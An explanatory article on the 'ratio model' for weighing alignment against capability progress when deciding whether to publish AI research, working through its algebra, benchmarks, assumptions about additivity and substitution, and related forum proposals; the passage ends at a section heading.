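# The ratio model of alignment and capability research, and when it holds

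## What is the ratio model, and what question was it built to answer?

The ratio model is a simplified picture of how artificial intelligence (AI) research leads to a good or bad outcome. It treats progress in making AI systems powerful and progress in making them do what their developers intend as two quantities that accumulate over time. It was built to help judge research that adds to both.

The practical problem behind the ratio model is usually whether and how to publish a result. Suppose a researcher finds a way for a neural network (a program that learns from examples, and the basis of most current AI) to flag inputs unlike anything in its training data. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs would then mark a picture of a teapot as unfamiliar instead of labelling it a dog. That looks good for safety, because a system that flags unfamiliar cases can hand them to a person. But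 it also makes the network more useful, and other developers could use the technique in stronger systems. The researcher can run a large public demonstration, publish quietly or tell no one, and the best choice isn't obvious.

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or brings more powerful systems closer. Alignment research makes AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much work does both. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they preferred more likely. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, worked on the method for years. According to *What just happened?*, a critical history by an author who joined OpenAI in 2021, the company's raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to those of a version of GPT-3 with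 more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). ChatGPT used ideas and techniques from InstructGPT, and its launch drew many billions of dollars into the field. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if the company had simply trained it to imitate good dialogues. The essay's author finds this hard to believe. Informed people thus still disagree about how much this alignment work added to capability.

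### Differential technological development

The idea that the order of inventions matters predates this dispute. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named it differential technological development. He argued that people may be unable to stop a technology for good, but that they have some power over how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He concluded that they should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. The forum post *Differential technological development* collects his statements of the principle, including a nanotechnology example in which it is desirable to develop defensive systems before offensive ones.

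Many alignment researchers applied the principle to their own field. *What just happened?* sums up their plan as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities", and adds that this began as a background consideration and only later became much of the justification for research. The essay also warns that the criterion is easy to abuse, because the future could go in so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find one in which a favourite project helps.

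Bostrom's principle gives clear guidance when the protective and dangerous technologies are separate, but much less when the same paper advances both. The researcher with the teapot result cannot speed up the safety half while holding back the other, and needs to know how much capability progress is acceptable for a given amount of alignment progress. Conjecture, an AI alignment company, faced this problem as an organisation and published its internal policy on infohazards, meaning information that can do harm by spreading, such as results that bring powerful AI closer. Its staff remarked that people had written a great deal about such information but had seldom turned the discussion into a policy that anyone could follow. The ratio model is meant to be more general, providing a single comparison that would apply to any paper.

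### How the model arose

The model came out of a 2022 online discussion among alignment researchers, which started from an essay about how private they should keep their work. Its author held that the hard part of alignment is largely understanding intelligence, and that this understanding naturally yields insights into how to build it. Even so, the author recommended secrecy only for the rare result that would directly raise capability by a lot. The author argued that almost nobody outside the field picks up theoretical work, because turning theory into a working system takes months at least, and practitioners sensibly wait for an impressive demonstration before they pay attention.

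Some readers were not reassured. One pointed out that the next major advance will most likely come from a few pioneers who already know what they are looking for and will search obscure literature to find it. Another asked how a paper that nobody reads could help with alignment either.

In this discussion, a commenter brought up the network that flags unfamiliar inputs, along with a rule of thumb. Under this rule, research is good if its ratio of alignment to capability is higher than the average for all current research. A lot of research, such as work on computer hardware, is purely about capability, so the average is low and almost any research with some alignment in it passes. The commenter was not sure the rule was a good one.

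The rule is easy to satisfy. In *Reshaping the AI Industry*, Ruthenis (2022) roughly estimated that there was one part safety research to 49 parts other AI research. Ruthenis meant this to show neglect, not to measure progress, but if we take it as the average ratio, a paper that did forty times as much for capability as for alignment would still count as an improvement.

The privacy essay's author replied that raising the ratio was not enough to ensure survival, but suspected that a better version of the idea could be found. Suppose the world needs one unit of alignment for every ten units of capability, but produces one for every 49. Papers with a ratio of one to forty raise the average, yet the world still falls far short of the ratio it needs to survive. A paper that beats the average improves the ratio, but possibly by far too little.

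Another participant thought the rule might be a garbled version of their own argument, which was that if capability researchers will carry on regardless, persuading them to produce alignment results as well, without speeding them up, is a gain. This is a much safer claim because there is no added capability to weigh against the alignment results. The same participant withdrew a second argument, that the safety field was too small to contribute much to capability even if it tried. That may have been true of the field at the time, but it fails in the futures where the field becomes good enough to solve alignment.

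### Model 1

The next step was to write the rule of thumb down as an explicit model, which its proposer labelled simply "Model 1". It has five quantities:

- *a* is the number of units of alignment that one paper, or other piece of research, adds.
- *c* is the number of units of capability that the same paper adds.
- *A* is the number of units of alignment, counted from today, that a good outcome requires.
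- *C* is the number of units of capability, counted from today, at which someone builds a powerful AI.
- *R*, the world ratio, is the number of units of alignment that the rest of the world produces for each unit of capability it produces.

The powerful AI exists as soon as the capability total reaches *C*. If the alignment total has reached *A* by then, the AI is aligned. Otherwise it is unaligned, and there is no second attempt.

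Take *C* = 1,000 and *R* = 1/50. By the time the world has produced its thousand units of capability it has also produced twenty units of alignment. If a good outcome requires only five, things go well whatever one researcher does. If it requires two hundred, they go badly whatever one researcher does. A single paper can change the result only where *A* lies very close to twenty, in what one may call a marginal world. There the paper's *a* helps to fill the alignment total while its *c* brings the trigger forward and leaves everyone else less time, so that it helps if *a*/*c* is greater than *R*. (The proposer, in first writing this out, swapped the hopeless case and the safe one, but the slip does no damage to the rule.)

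The model also depends on what the researcher knows. Its proposer assumed the researcher has a good guess at *a*, *c* and *R* but is very uncertain about *A* and *C*. This reasonably describes someone who can see what the field is producing today but has little idea how hard the whole problem is, and it is part of the reason the model uses the average ratio as its benchmark.

The numbers *a* and *c* measure what publishing an idea changes in the world, rather than properties of the idea itself. The essay on privacy guesses that publishing 95% of the insights needed for some system would shorten the time before strangers built it by perhaps 10%, and that publishing all of them, without an impressive demonstration, would shorten it by perhaps 20%. These are one person's intuitions, and a critic worried that a stranger might supply the missing 5% at the worst moment. If they are even roughly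 right, though, the same idea has a much smaller *c* as a dry theoretical note than as a demonstration. Its *a* will often be smaller as a note too, since alignment researchers also have to notice the work. *a* and *c* are also likely to be large together because, as the essay concedes, the futures in which a piece of theory turns out to matter for alignment are the ones in which it is most likely to matter for capability.

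### Fungible, additive, continuous

The proposer of Model 1 doubted it from the start, calling it "a dubious assumption" to treat alignment and capability as continuous, fungible quantities that slowly accumulate. Another participant concluded that the model makes sense only if research progress is in some way fungible or additive. These words are close in meaning, but the example of saving money for a large purchase can illustrate the difference.

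Things are fungible if one can take the place of another. A pound from wages adds as much to a savings account as a pound from a birthday present. In research, fungibility would mean that if one group fails to produce its ten units of alignment, ten units from another group on another topic would make up for it.

Things are additive if their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. Fungible things are not always additive. Two identical discount coupons are interchangeable, but if the shop accepts only one per purchase, the second saves nothing. Similarly, if two papers solve the same problem, the second adds nothing to the first. The joint effect can also be greater than the sum, as when two results are useless apart but valuable together.

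Progress is continuous if it comes in amounts small enough to treat as a smooth flow. Monthly savings, for example, build up almost continuously, while an inheritance arrives all at once, even though a pound is worth the same from either source.

People who call research progress fungible may mean either of two things, and the ratio model needs both to be true. The first is that alignment results can replace one another, so that it makes sense to speak of a total. The second is that alignment can be weighed against capability at some rate of exchange. A researcher might accept the first claim and still have no idea how much alignment work would offset a given advance in capability. One participant in the 2022 discussion made roughly this complaint, that the model didn't explain what to picture when comparing a result's uses for alignment with its uses for capability.

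Model 1 contains a rate of exchange between alignment and capability, which comes from lost time. Each unit of capability that a paper adds is one that the rest of the world no longer has to produce before the trigger, so the world also doesn't produce the *R* units of alignment that would have come alongside it. Alignment never turns into capability or cancels it. The rate is meaningful only if alignment results can replace one another. Otherwise, whether a paper makes a good outcome more likely would depend on which results the world still lacked, and no single benchmark would work for every paper.

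### The five assumptions

The model depends on five assumptions. Its proposer drew attention to the first three, and the other two are built into the set-up.

1. Units add up. Each result contributes the same amount whatever else researchers have already found, and this holds for alignment and for capability alike.

2. Progress is smooth. Both totals climb in small steps, and any one paper is a small part of the climb. If a single breakthrough could supply most of *A*, the ratio of ordinary papers would reveal little about how things will end.

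3. The world ratio holds steady. The rest of the world keeps producing alignment and capability in today's proportion until the trigger, and it does so in the marginal worlds in particular, since those are the only ones where the paper matters. A deep pessimist would reject this. Someone who thinks that only an extraordinary stroke of luck can save the situation should want to hold off all research for as long as possible, to leave time for the luck to arrive, or else to publish whatever is most likely to make the world take the danger seriously. For that person the ratio of an individual paper hardly matters.

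4. The two stocks do not affect each other. Apart from the *a* and *c* already counted, alignment results do not make later capability research faster, and stronger AI systems do not make alignment research easier. One participant in 2022 already expected otherwise, on the grounds that alignment writing in the training data of future AI systems could make those systems better at alignment research in particular.

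5. A fixed capability total is the trigger. Someone builds the powerful AI when capability reaches *C*, however safe or unsafe it then appears, and no weaker system does irreparable harm before that point.

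## Which ratio must a piece of research beat?

In the ratio model, a paper helps if its ratio of alignment to capability is higher than that of the research it displaces. The displaced research is whatever the rest of the world would otherwise have done just before the trigger. Nobody can observe the ratio of that research in advance, so people use stand-ins, such as the average ratio for all research today or the ratio that a good outcome requires. A paper can beat one stand-in but not another.

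### Deriving the rule

Suppose first that the researcher publishes nothing. The rest of the world then has to produce all *C* units of capability, and it produces *R* units of alignment with each one. When capability reaches the trigger, total alignment is *RC*.

Now suppose the researcher publishes a paper that adds *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capability. The trigger is still at *C*, but the rest of the world needs to produce only *C* − *c* units to get there. It produces *R*(*C* − *c*) units of alignment on the way, and the paper supplies another *a*. The alignment total at the trigger is therefore

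*R*(*C* − *c*) + *a* = *RC* + (*a* − *Rc*).

So the paper changes the total by *a* − *Rc*, where *Rc* is the alignment that other people would have produced while working out those *c* units of capability themselves. If *a*/*c* is larger than *R*, this change is positive, and the world reaches the trigger with more alignment than it would have had without the paper.

Suppose *R* = 0.1 and *C* = 1,000, so that the world has 100 units of alignment at the trigger if the researcher publishes nothing. A paper with *a* = 2 and *c* = 10 leaves the world 990 units of capability to produce. The world produces 99 units of alignment alongside them, and the paper's two make 101. If the paper has *a* = 2 and *c* = 30 instead, the world produces only 97 units of alignment before the trigger, and the total is 99. The paper adds two units in both cases, but in the second it brings the trigger forward by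 the time in which everyone else would have produced three.

How much one unit matters depends on what the researcher believes about *A*. Suppose they think every value from 50 to 250 is equally likely. A total of 100 then has a 25% chance of being enough. The paper with ten units of capability raises this chance to 25.5%, and the one with thirty lowers it to 24.5%. Half a percentage point would be a very large effect for a single real paper, and it appears here only because the example uses small round numbers.

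The ratio *a*/*c* determines whether a paper helps, but *a* − *Rc* measures how much it helps, and the two can rank papers differently. With *R* still at 0.1, a short theoretical note with *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.1 has a ratio of 1 and improves the total by 0.09 units. A major paper with *a* = 20 and *c* = 100 has a ratio of only 0.2 but improves the total by 10 units. A researcher who always chose the project with the best ratio would write the note and forgo an improvement more than a hundred times as large. The ratio is therefore a reasonable test for whether to publish finished work, but a poor guide to what to work on.

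### Marginal worlds

The paper that raises the total from 100 to 101 changes the outcome only if *A* is between 100 and 101, and the paper that lowers it from 100 to 99 does damage only if *A* is between 99 and 100. The marginal worlds in this example are the ones where *A* falls in either range.

Outside them, the world is safe when the alignment it needs per unit of capability, *A*/*C*, is far below the alignment it supplies per unit, *R*. (The first write-up of Model 1 had this the wrong way round.) In the example, if *A* were 10, *A*/*C* would be 0.01, and the world would reach the trigger with ten times the alignment it needed. If *A* were 1,000, it would have a tenth of what it needed.

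In a marginal world, need and supply almost match, so *R* and *A*/*C* are nearly equal. A researcher who knew they were in such a world could use either as the benchmark and get the same answer. The choice matters only because the researcher doesn't know which world they are in and has a firmer idea of one ratio than of the other.

### The research that a paper displaces

If *R* changes over time, contrary to the assumption in Model 1, then today's ratio, the average up to the trigger and the ratio at the very end differ. A piece of research must beat the ratio at the very end.

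This is because a paper published today brings the trigger forward, while other alignment researchers still do their work in the same order as before. When the trigger comes, they haven't done the work they would have done last. A paper that adds *c* units of capability therefore prevents the alignment progress that would have come with the final *c* units, even if the paper came out many years earlier.

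Suppose the world produces 0.02 units of alignment per unit of capability for the next 800 units, then 0.1 for the last 200, perhaps because companies become alarmed by their own systems. Total alignment at the trigger is 16 + 20 = 36, and the average ratio is 0.036. A paper with *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 10 has a ratio of 0.05, which beats both today's ratio and the average. But its ten units of capability replace ten from the final stretch, which would have produced one unit of alignment, so the total falls to 35.5.

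It can also go the other way. If companies are racing at the end, they may neglect alignment more than they do now. Say the ratio is 0.04 for the first 800 units and 0.01 for the last 200, for a total of 34. A paper with *a* = 0.2 and *c* = 10 has only half of today's ratio, but the time it takes away would have yielded just 0.1 units of alignment, and the total rises to 34.1. A researcher who thinks the last months before the trigger will be careless ones should therefore be more willing to publish than today's average suggests. (This treats time as valuable only for the research that people do in it. Some alignment work may need calendar time for its own sake, which would count against publishing.)

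The benchmark also depends on whose research the paper displaces. The final units of capability will probably come from the few companies with the most advanced systems, whose ratio can be very different from the whole field's. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives old headcounts of about one safety researcher to every 300 capability researchers overall, but about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team in a company of around 400. If headcounts were a fair measure of progress, which is doubtful, a paper with one unit of alignment to a hundred of capability would beat the field's ratio but not OpenAI's.

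The benchmark depends heavily on what these companies will do at the end, which is harder to guess than what they do now. In *Alignment progress doesn't compensate for higher capabilities* (2025), Rogero describes a scenario in which an AI company devotes 5% of its resources to reducing the risk that its systems take over. Rogero considers this a fairly accurate picture of current priorities, but finds it easier to understand a plan with the proportions reversed, in which a company waits until its AI can automate research and then spends 95% on alignment and safety. If a unit of resources produced the same amount of progress in alignment as in capabilities, the final ratio would be 1/19 with the current split and 19 with the reversed one. A researcher who expected the reversal should hold back almost any work that advances capabilities, because the time at the end would be so productive for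 alignment. If no reversal were expected, a paper with one unit of alignment to fifteen of capability would be worth publishing, since 1/15 is higher than 1/19.

### If everyone follows the rule

The average for all research also changes when people follow the rule. Suppose that every year until the trigger, companies that do no alignment work add 100 units of capability. Alignment researchers do three kinds of work: theory (6 units of alignment and 10 of capability a year), training methods (5 and 100) and public demonstrations (1 and 150). Altogether, the world produces 12 units of alignment and 360 of capability a year, a ratio of 0.033.

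The demonstrations, at 0.007, clearly fail the test. If that work stops, the world's ratio rises to 11/210, or 0.052. The training methods, at 0.05, passed while the demonstrations continued but now narrowly fail. If work on them stops too, the world's ratio rises to 6/110, or 0.055. For every thousand units of capability, the world gets about 33 units of alignment if everything continues, 52 if only the demonstrations stop, and 55 if only the theory continues.

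Whether the people who work on training methods should stop depends on what others do. If they stop while the demonstrations continue, the ratio drops to 7/260, or 0.027. The same paper can be worth publishing while colleagues are careless but not once they become careful. The right benchmark for a single researcher is the ratio given what others will actually do, while for a research community agreeing on a common policy it is the ratio that would hold after everyone complied.

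### When the required ratio is the benchmark

The derivation above suits someone who knows *R* but is unsure how hard alignment will be. Other people instead have a definite view of how much alignment the world needs, but little idea how seriously governments and companies will take it.

Suppose such a person is sure that *A* = 100 and *C* = 1,000, so the required ratio is 0.1. The world fails if *R* ends up well below 0.1 and succeeds if it ends up well above. A single paper matters only if *R* ends up very close to 0.1, so the test is whether *a*/*c* exceeds *A*/*C*, as the proposer of Model 1 pointed out.

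Suppose today's ratio is 0.02 and a paper has *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 10, a ratio of 0.05. If the world stays at 0.02, the paper raises the total from 20 units to 20.3, which is still almost 80 short. If *R* rises to 0.3, the paper lowers the total from 300 to 297.5, which is more than enough either way. But if *R* is 0.1002, the world would have narrowly succeeded with 100.2 units, and the paper cuts this to about 99.7. The paper raises the total only in worlds that fail anyway, and in the few worlds where it changes the outcome, it causes failure.

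For someone confident that the required ratio is far above the current one, the rule of thumb from the 2022 discussion is therefore worse than insufficient, because a paper whose ratio falls between the two does harm in every world where it makes a difference.

A commenter in the same discussion suggested an equivalent test. Research passes the test if it solves a larger fraction of the remaining alignment problem than of the remaining capability problem. In symbols, the test is *a*/*A* > *c*/*C*, which rearranges to *a*/*c* > *A*/*C*, the comparison with the required ratio. The paper in the last example fails because it solves 0.5% of the remaining alignment problem and 1% of the remaining capability problem.

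The commenter thought that a good outcome would follow if all research passed this test, and in the model it would. If every piece of work solves a larger fraction of alignment than of capability, alignment is complete by the time the capability fractions add up to 100%. But some research is pure capability research, so not all of it will pass. The commenter also thought that a piece of research had to pass the test to help at all, which is true only for people who know *A*/*C*. The researcher in the earlier example knows that *R* is 0.1 and thinks that *A* lies anywhere from 50 to 250, with an average of 150. A paper with *a* = 1.2 and *c* = 10 solves 0.8% of an average-sized alignment problem and 1% of the capability problem, so it fails the test. Yet it raises total alignment work from 100 to 100.2 and improves the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points. The average is the wrong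 size to use here because a world that needs 150 units fails with or without the paper. The paper can change the outcome only if *A* is about 100, in which case it solves 1.2% of the alignment problem and passes the test.

Comparing fractions has a large practical advantage because it requires no common unit for alignment and capability, and people do guess how much of the alignment problem is left. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, for instance, contains a guess that the work might be 10% to 20% done and doesn't look on track to be finished in time. Suppose the figure is 15% and, purely as an assumption, that capability is halfway to the trigger. Then the first half of capability came with 15% of the alignment work, and the second half has to come with the other 85%, so the required ratio is nearly six times the historical one. It would be four times the historical ratio at 20% done, and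 nine times at 10%. A paper whose ratio is three times the historical average would fail the test throughout that range.

Other informed observers also think that the world is supplying too little. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a set of self-described intuitions about early 2026, says that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but that the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes. If this is right, *R* is positive but still below what a good outcome requires. Rogero is much more pessimistic, and argues that alignment is at least as hard as capability while companies spend most of their resources on capability. On the 5% figure, and again treating resources as progress, the supply would have to rise about nineteenfold before the world came near the margin. For anyone confident in such a view, today's average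 is almost irrelevant to whether a paper helps.

### Averaging over marginal worlds

Most researchers are presumably unsure about both ratios, so they need a benchmark that covers the whole range of cases. That benchmark is the average of *R* over the marginal worlds.

The benchmark is a weighted average of the possible values of *R*. Each value's weight is its probability multiplied by the chance that *A* lies within a unit or so of *RC*, the alignment total that the world would reach at that ratio. If the ratio changes over time, the total comes from the whole path, but the benchmark averages only the ratio in the final stretch.

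Suppose *R* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 and *C* is 1,000, so the total will be either 50 or 150. Suppose also that the researcher thinks *A* is three times as likely to be close to 150 as to 50. The higher value of *R* then gets three times the weight of the lower one, and the benchmark is (0.05 + 3 × 0.15)/4 = 0.125.

The plain average of the two values is 0.1, and a paper with *a* = 1.1 and *c* = 10 would beat it. This paper adds 0.6 units to the total in the world with the lower ratio and subtracts 0.4 in the world with the higher ratio. But a unit is three times as likely to matter in the world with the higher ratio, so on balance the paper makes a good outcome less likely.

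The simpler benchmarks are special cases of this one. If the researcher is certain of *R*, every marginal world has the same *R*, so the average is *R* whatever the weights. If the researcher is certain of *A*/*C*, the marginal worlds are those in which *R* is close to *A*/*C*, so the average is *A*/*C*. Today's ratio is correct only if the researcher also expects it to last until the trigger in the marginal worlds.

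So the benchmark depends partly on what one thinks success would look like. Someone who believes that things will go well only if companies and governments greatly increase their alignment work should use a high benchmark, however unlikely they think the increase is. Someone who thinks that the present effort is roughly what the problem needs can use today's ratio. Two researchers might agree on a paper's *a* and *c*, and on everything the world is doing now, and still reasonably disagree about whether to publish it.

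### Counting paths

A forum writer's version of the ratio model counts "paths" instead of using units. The writer wanted a rough way to decide which research to support, fund or pursue, and disliked discussing AI research in terms of acceleration because a single number for the speed of the whole field doesn't help anyone choose between projects. The writer compared this with industrial safety, where nobody makes a factory safer by asking for lower economic growth.

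A path is a way to make progress. The idea is that an outcome becomes more likely the more paths lead to it. To count as a path, a finding must be good enough to have a name, and later research must refer to it or someone must apply it to a real system. A researcher's private hunch that something in a neural network looks odd doesn't count until it meets these conditions. In the writer's invented example, researchers studying the inner workings of neural networks discover a behaviour called "schlokking". If one paper extends the finding and another uses it to predict what a language model will output, that makes two alignment paths. If a third paper exploits schlokking to shorten training, and a fourth shows how to get the same behaviour faster by design, that makes two capability paths. The project's path ratio is then 2:2, or 1:1.

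The writer then compared this with the ratio for all research done so far. Equal progress seemed absurd, so the writer considered 1:10, 1:100 and 1:1,000. Of these, 1:100 seemed the most plausible, but the examples use the more optimistic 1:10. These are guesses, and the writer admitted knowing too little of the literature to do better. The writer proposed going ahead with a project if it improves the total ratio. When the total is 1:10, a project expected to produce nine capability paths for each alignment path is still a net gain. If there are hardly any alignment paths, one should go ahead regardless, since there is otherwise no hope.

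The writer noted that the model leaves out probabilities and treats uncertainty only as a range of possible path counts. It also leaves out time, although the writer suspected that capability research might go through its cycles of discovery and use faster than alignment research. It counts all paths equally, so a minor extension is worth as much as a breakthrough. The writer suggested giving important paths more weight, for example by counting a result twice if two major AI companies adopt it.

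The rule's most serious flaw is that it doesn't account for time. Suppose that research so far has produced 100 alignment paths and 1,000 capability paths, a ratio of 1:10. The trigger is another 200 capability paths away, and the world will produce one alignment path for every two capability paths until then. Without any new project, the world will reach the trigger with 200 alignment paths. Now add a project that yields 10 alignment paths and 50 capability paths, a ratio of 1:5. Today's total improves to 110:1,050, or about 1:9.5, so the project passes the rule. But the rest of the world will now produce only 150 more capability paths before the trigger, and with them 75 alignment paths instead of 100. The world then reaches the trigger with 100 + 10 + 75 = 185 alignment paths, 15 fewer than without the project.

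Trying to improve the total ratio is sound at the trigger, because the capability total there is the same with or without the project, so a better ratio means more alignment research. Applying the same idea to today's total is a mistake, because that total consists of research people have already done, which no new project can displace.

The exception for a world with hardly any alignment paths has a similar flaw. If nobody else will produce any alignment before the trigger, *R* is zero and any project that adds some alignment helps, however much it advances capability. But a short list of past successes doesn't show that *R* is zero. A young field may have produced very little so far and still be about to produce a great deal, in which case an early push on capability would do a lot of harm.

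The writer noticed that the rule was extremely permissive, and had never seen a proposal for alignment research that seemed likely to help capability in ten times as many ways as alignment. The writer therefore concluded that alignment research is almost always worth the risk. Much of that confidence comes from the choice of 1:10. With a benchmark of 1:2, a project fails if it produces more than two capability paths for each alignment path, which is much easier to imagine. Schlokking has a ratio of 1:1, so it would pass both benchmarks if all its paths were equally important. But if each of its two capability paths were three times as important as an alignment path, its ratio would be 2:6, and it would pass at 1:10 but fail at 1:2.

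## When do research results add up?

The ratio model holds only if each paper's *a* and *c* stay the same whatever other researchers find. A participant in the 2022 discussion suggested three ways results might add up like this: each might take a fixed amount of time off the remaining work, have an independent chance of success, or clear a separate obstacle. All three happen in real research, but the conditions are stricter than they look.

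### Saving time

If results save time, we can measure alignment and capability in months. The outcome is good if researchers solve alignment before someone builds powerful AI. So a paper that saves alignment researchers eight months and capability researchers five improves the margin by three months, and the benchmark ratio is 1.

This is the earlier rule expressed in months. If the world produces 12 units of alignment and 120 of capability a year, eight months of alignment is 8 units and five months of capability is 50. The paper's ratio is therefore 0.16, higher than the world's 0.1. Months are also easier to picture than units, which partly answers the participant who wondered what to imagine when comparing alignment with capability.

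The time saved by different results adds up if tasks come one after another. Say alignment requires a theoretical task that takes six years, followed by an engineering task that takes four. A paper that cuts three years from the theory and another that cuts one year from the engineering reduce the total from ten years to six, and it doesn't matter which appears first.

If teams can do both tasks at once, the project takes only as long as the longer one, the theory, which takes six years. Cutting three years from the theory then saves only two, because the engineering still takes four. Cutting three years from the engineering saves nothing. Making both cuts leaves three years of theory and one of engineering, which saves three years, more than the two cuts save separately. The engineering paper therefore saves a year if someone else publishes the theory paper, and nothing otherwise.

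Time savings also fail to add up when they are proportional. A tool that halves the remaining work cuts ten years to five, and a second such tool then saves only two and a half. Better software for inspecting neural networks probably works like this, since it speeds up many later experiments instead of removing a particular one. Each such tool lowers the logarithm of the remaining time by the same amount, so we can add reductions in the logarithm instead of months saved.

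### Independent chances of success

Some research resembles a set of independent attempts more than a sequence of tasks. Two groups might pursue different approaches to alignment, each with a 20% chance of working, where either would be enough. The chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance of success is 36%, not 40%. With ten such groups, the chance of success is 89%, while adding the percentages would give 200%.

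The groups' contributions add up if we measure alignment as minus the natural logarithm of the chance of failure. Each group contributes 0.223 units, so two groups contribute 0.446 (a 64% chance of failure) and ten contribute 2.23 (an 11% chance).

In these units the ratio rule works without a threshold. The world has some total at the trigger, and a paper changes that total by *a* − *Rc*, as before. Going from 0.5 units to 0.6 lowers the chance of failure from 61% to 55%, and going from 3.0 to 3.1 lowers it from 5.0% to 4.5%. Each step removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. A paper whose *a*/*c* exceeds *R* therefore helps however large the total is, although a unit lowers the risk by much less once the risk is small.

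All this depends on the attempts being independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether alignment techniques fail independently. They consider defence in depth, which means stacking several protections that are each meant to be enough alone. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, the risk stays at 10%.

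Even a fairly small chance of a common cause of failure can make later techniques add much less than the first. If there is a 5% chance of some condition that defeats every technique, and each technique's other failures are independent and bring its total risk of failure to 10%, then one technique leaves a risk of 10% and two leave about 5.3%, but no number of them can bring it below 5%. In natural-log units, the first technique developers adopt is worth 2.3, the second 0.64, and all later ones together about 0.05.

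Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven ways of failing, including developers unwilling to make sacrifices for safety and sudden jumps in capability. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable variation. The analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't give us a correlation to put into the model. But it supports their advice that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable. A paper's *a* then depends on which techniques already exist.

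### Separate bottlenecks

The remaining suggestion concerns problems that must all be solved, where solving one makes the others no easier. If there are ten such problems of equal size, each solution is a tenth of the work, but the benefit isn't proportional, and solving nine may protect nobody. If ten independent techniques each work 90% of the time, the chance of disaster is close to zero when one working technique is enough, but 65% when safety requires all ten to work.

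The ratio model allows for work that has no benefit until the end, since in Model 1 alignment work also has no benefit until the total reaches *A*. It has difficulty here because a surplus on one problem can't cover a gap in another. Say a good outcome requires 10 units of work on inspecting AI systems and 10 on supervising them, and that the world will have produced 12 and 8 by the trigger. The total is the required 20, but the outcome is bad. A paper that adds 2 units to supervision would make the outcome good and one that adds 3 to inspection wouldn't change it, yet adding up units would rank the inspection paper higher.

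Whether researchers can change topics matters a lot. If the people working on inspection could switch to supervision once they had their 10 units, their last 2 units of work would close the gap, and only the total would matter. So the ratio model can hold despite bottlenecks if researchers can switch topics and know which problem is furthest behind. It can't hold if the work needs specialists or nobody notices the gap until late.

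The problems may also differ greatly in size. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* points out that one part of a research problem may account for nearly all the difficulty, so progress on the rest helps only a little. A field that has solved nine problems out of ten could have done 5% of the work. The guess that alignment is 10% to 20% done could be wrong for this reason.

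### Between substitutes and complements

Economists use one formula to cover the range between results that replace one another freely and results that are useless apart. If *x* and *y* are the amounts of two kinds of alignment work, and both have equal weight, the formula for the effective total is

*T* = (½*x*^*r* + ½*y*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. It is the same for every mix of the two, so the formula is called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. When σ is infinite, the two are perfect substitutes and *T* is their average. When σ is zero, they are strict complements and *T* is the smaller amount. When σ is 1, *T* is the square root of *xy*, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case. If the amount of one kind of work is fixed, adding more of the other can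 raise *T* without limit when σ is 1 or more, but only up to a ceiling when σ is below 1.

The table takes 16 units of *x* and 4 of *y*, then adds 4 units to one or the other.

| σ | Total | Gain from 4 more units of *x* | Gain from 4 more units of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |

We can know what a paper adds without knowing what the rest of the field has done only if research results are perfect substitutes. At σ = 0.5, the same four units are worth sixteen times as much in the neglected area as in the crowded one. Time savings on successive tasks behave like perfect substitutes, as do the logarithms of independent probabilities. Parallel tasks are close to strict complements, as are bottlenecks when researchers can't move between them.

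The ratio model can still work as an approximation at intermediate values of σ. If papers are small, each unit of a given kind of work adds a roughly fixed amount to the total, so we can add papers together. At σ = 0.5 in this example, one unit of *x* adds about 0.08 and one unit of *y* adds about 1.28. These amounts depend on the mix of work, and the right ones to use are those for the mix that will exist at the trigger, because the total at that point determines the outcome. A researcher who chooses a topic because few people work on it today is assuming that it will still be neglected at the trigger.

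### The three pillars

Alignment research as a whole may also have substitutes. An online essay describes three "pillars" of a good outcome: technical alignment research, developers' willingness not to deploy an unsafe system, and coordination between the organisations that could deploy one. As an illustration, the essay supposes that success requires 100 points, which could be roughly 33 from each pillar, or 90 from one and 5 from each of the others.

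The essay's scenarios show how this substitution could work. A complete solution that any company can easily adopt may be enough even with fierce competition and poor leadership. If instead the American and Chinese governments are frightened enough to hold back for fifty years, someone has time to find a safe route even though technical progress is slow.

But the scenarios don't all fit a simple sum. In one, Google DeepMind has almost finished an aligned system when it gets false information that Microsoft is about to deploy its own, so it launches too early and causes a catastrophe. The technical work was nearly sufficient, and slightly better coordination would have been worth a great deal. The essay also sets a minimum for every pillar, since even a cheap and easy solution does nothing if developers don't use it. If the pillars combined as in Cobb–Douglas, the even split of 100 points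 would score 33 and the lopsided one only 13.

The pillars also affect one another. In the essay's example, a reliable way to read an AI system's thoughts earns 60 technical points and makes another 60 points on deployment decisions easy to get, because anyone can see whether a system is safe. The author suspected that the model would break down under closer scrutiny, and asked whether success requires the points to sum to 100.

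In the ratio model, *A*, the amount of alignment research that a good outcome requires, therefore depends on how careful and well coordinated developers are at the trigger, as well as on the technical problem. A paper that adds to the total can also lower *A* by making developers more cautious. A single *a* can represent such a paper only if we count both effects.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

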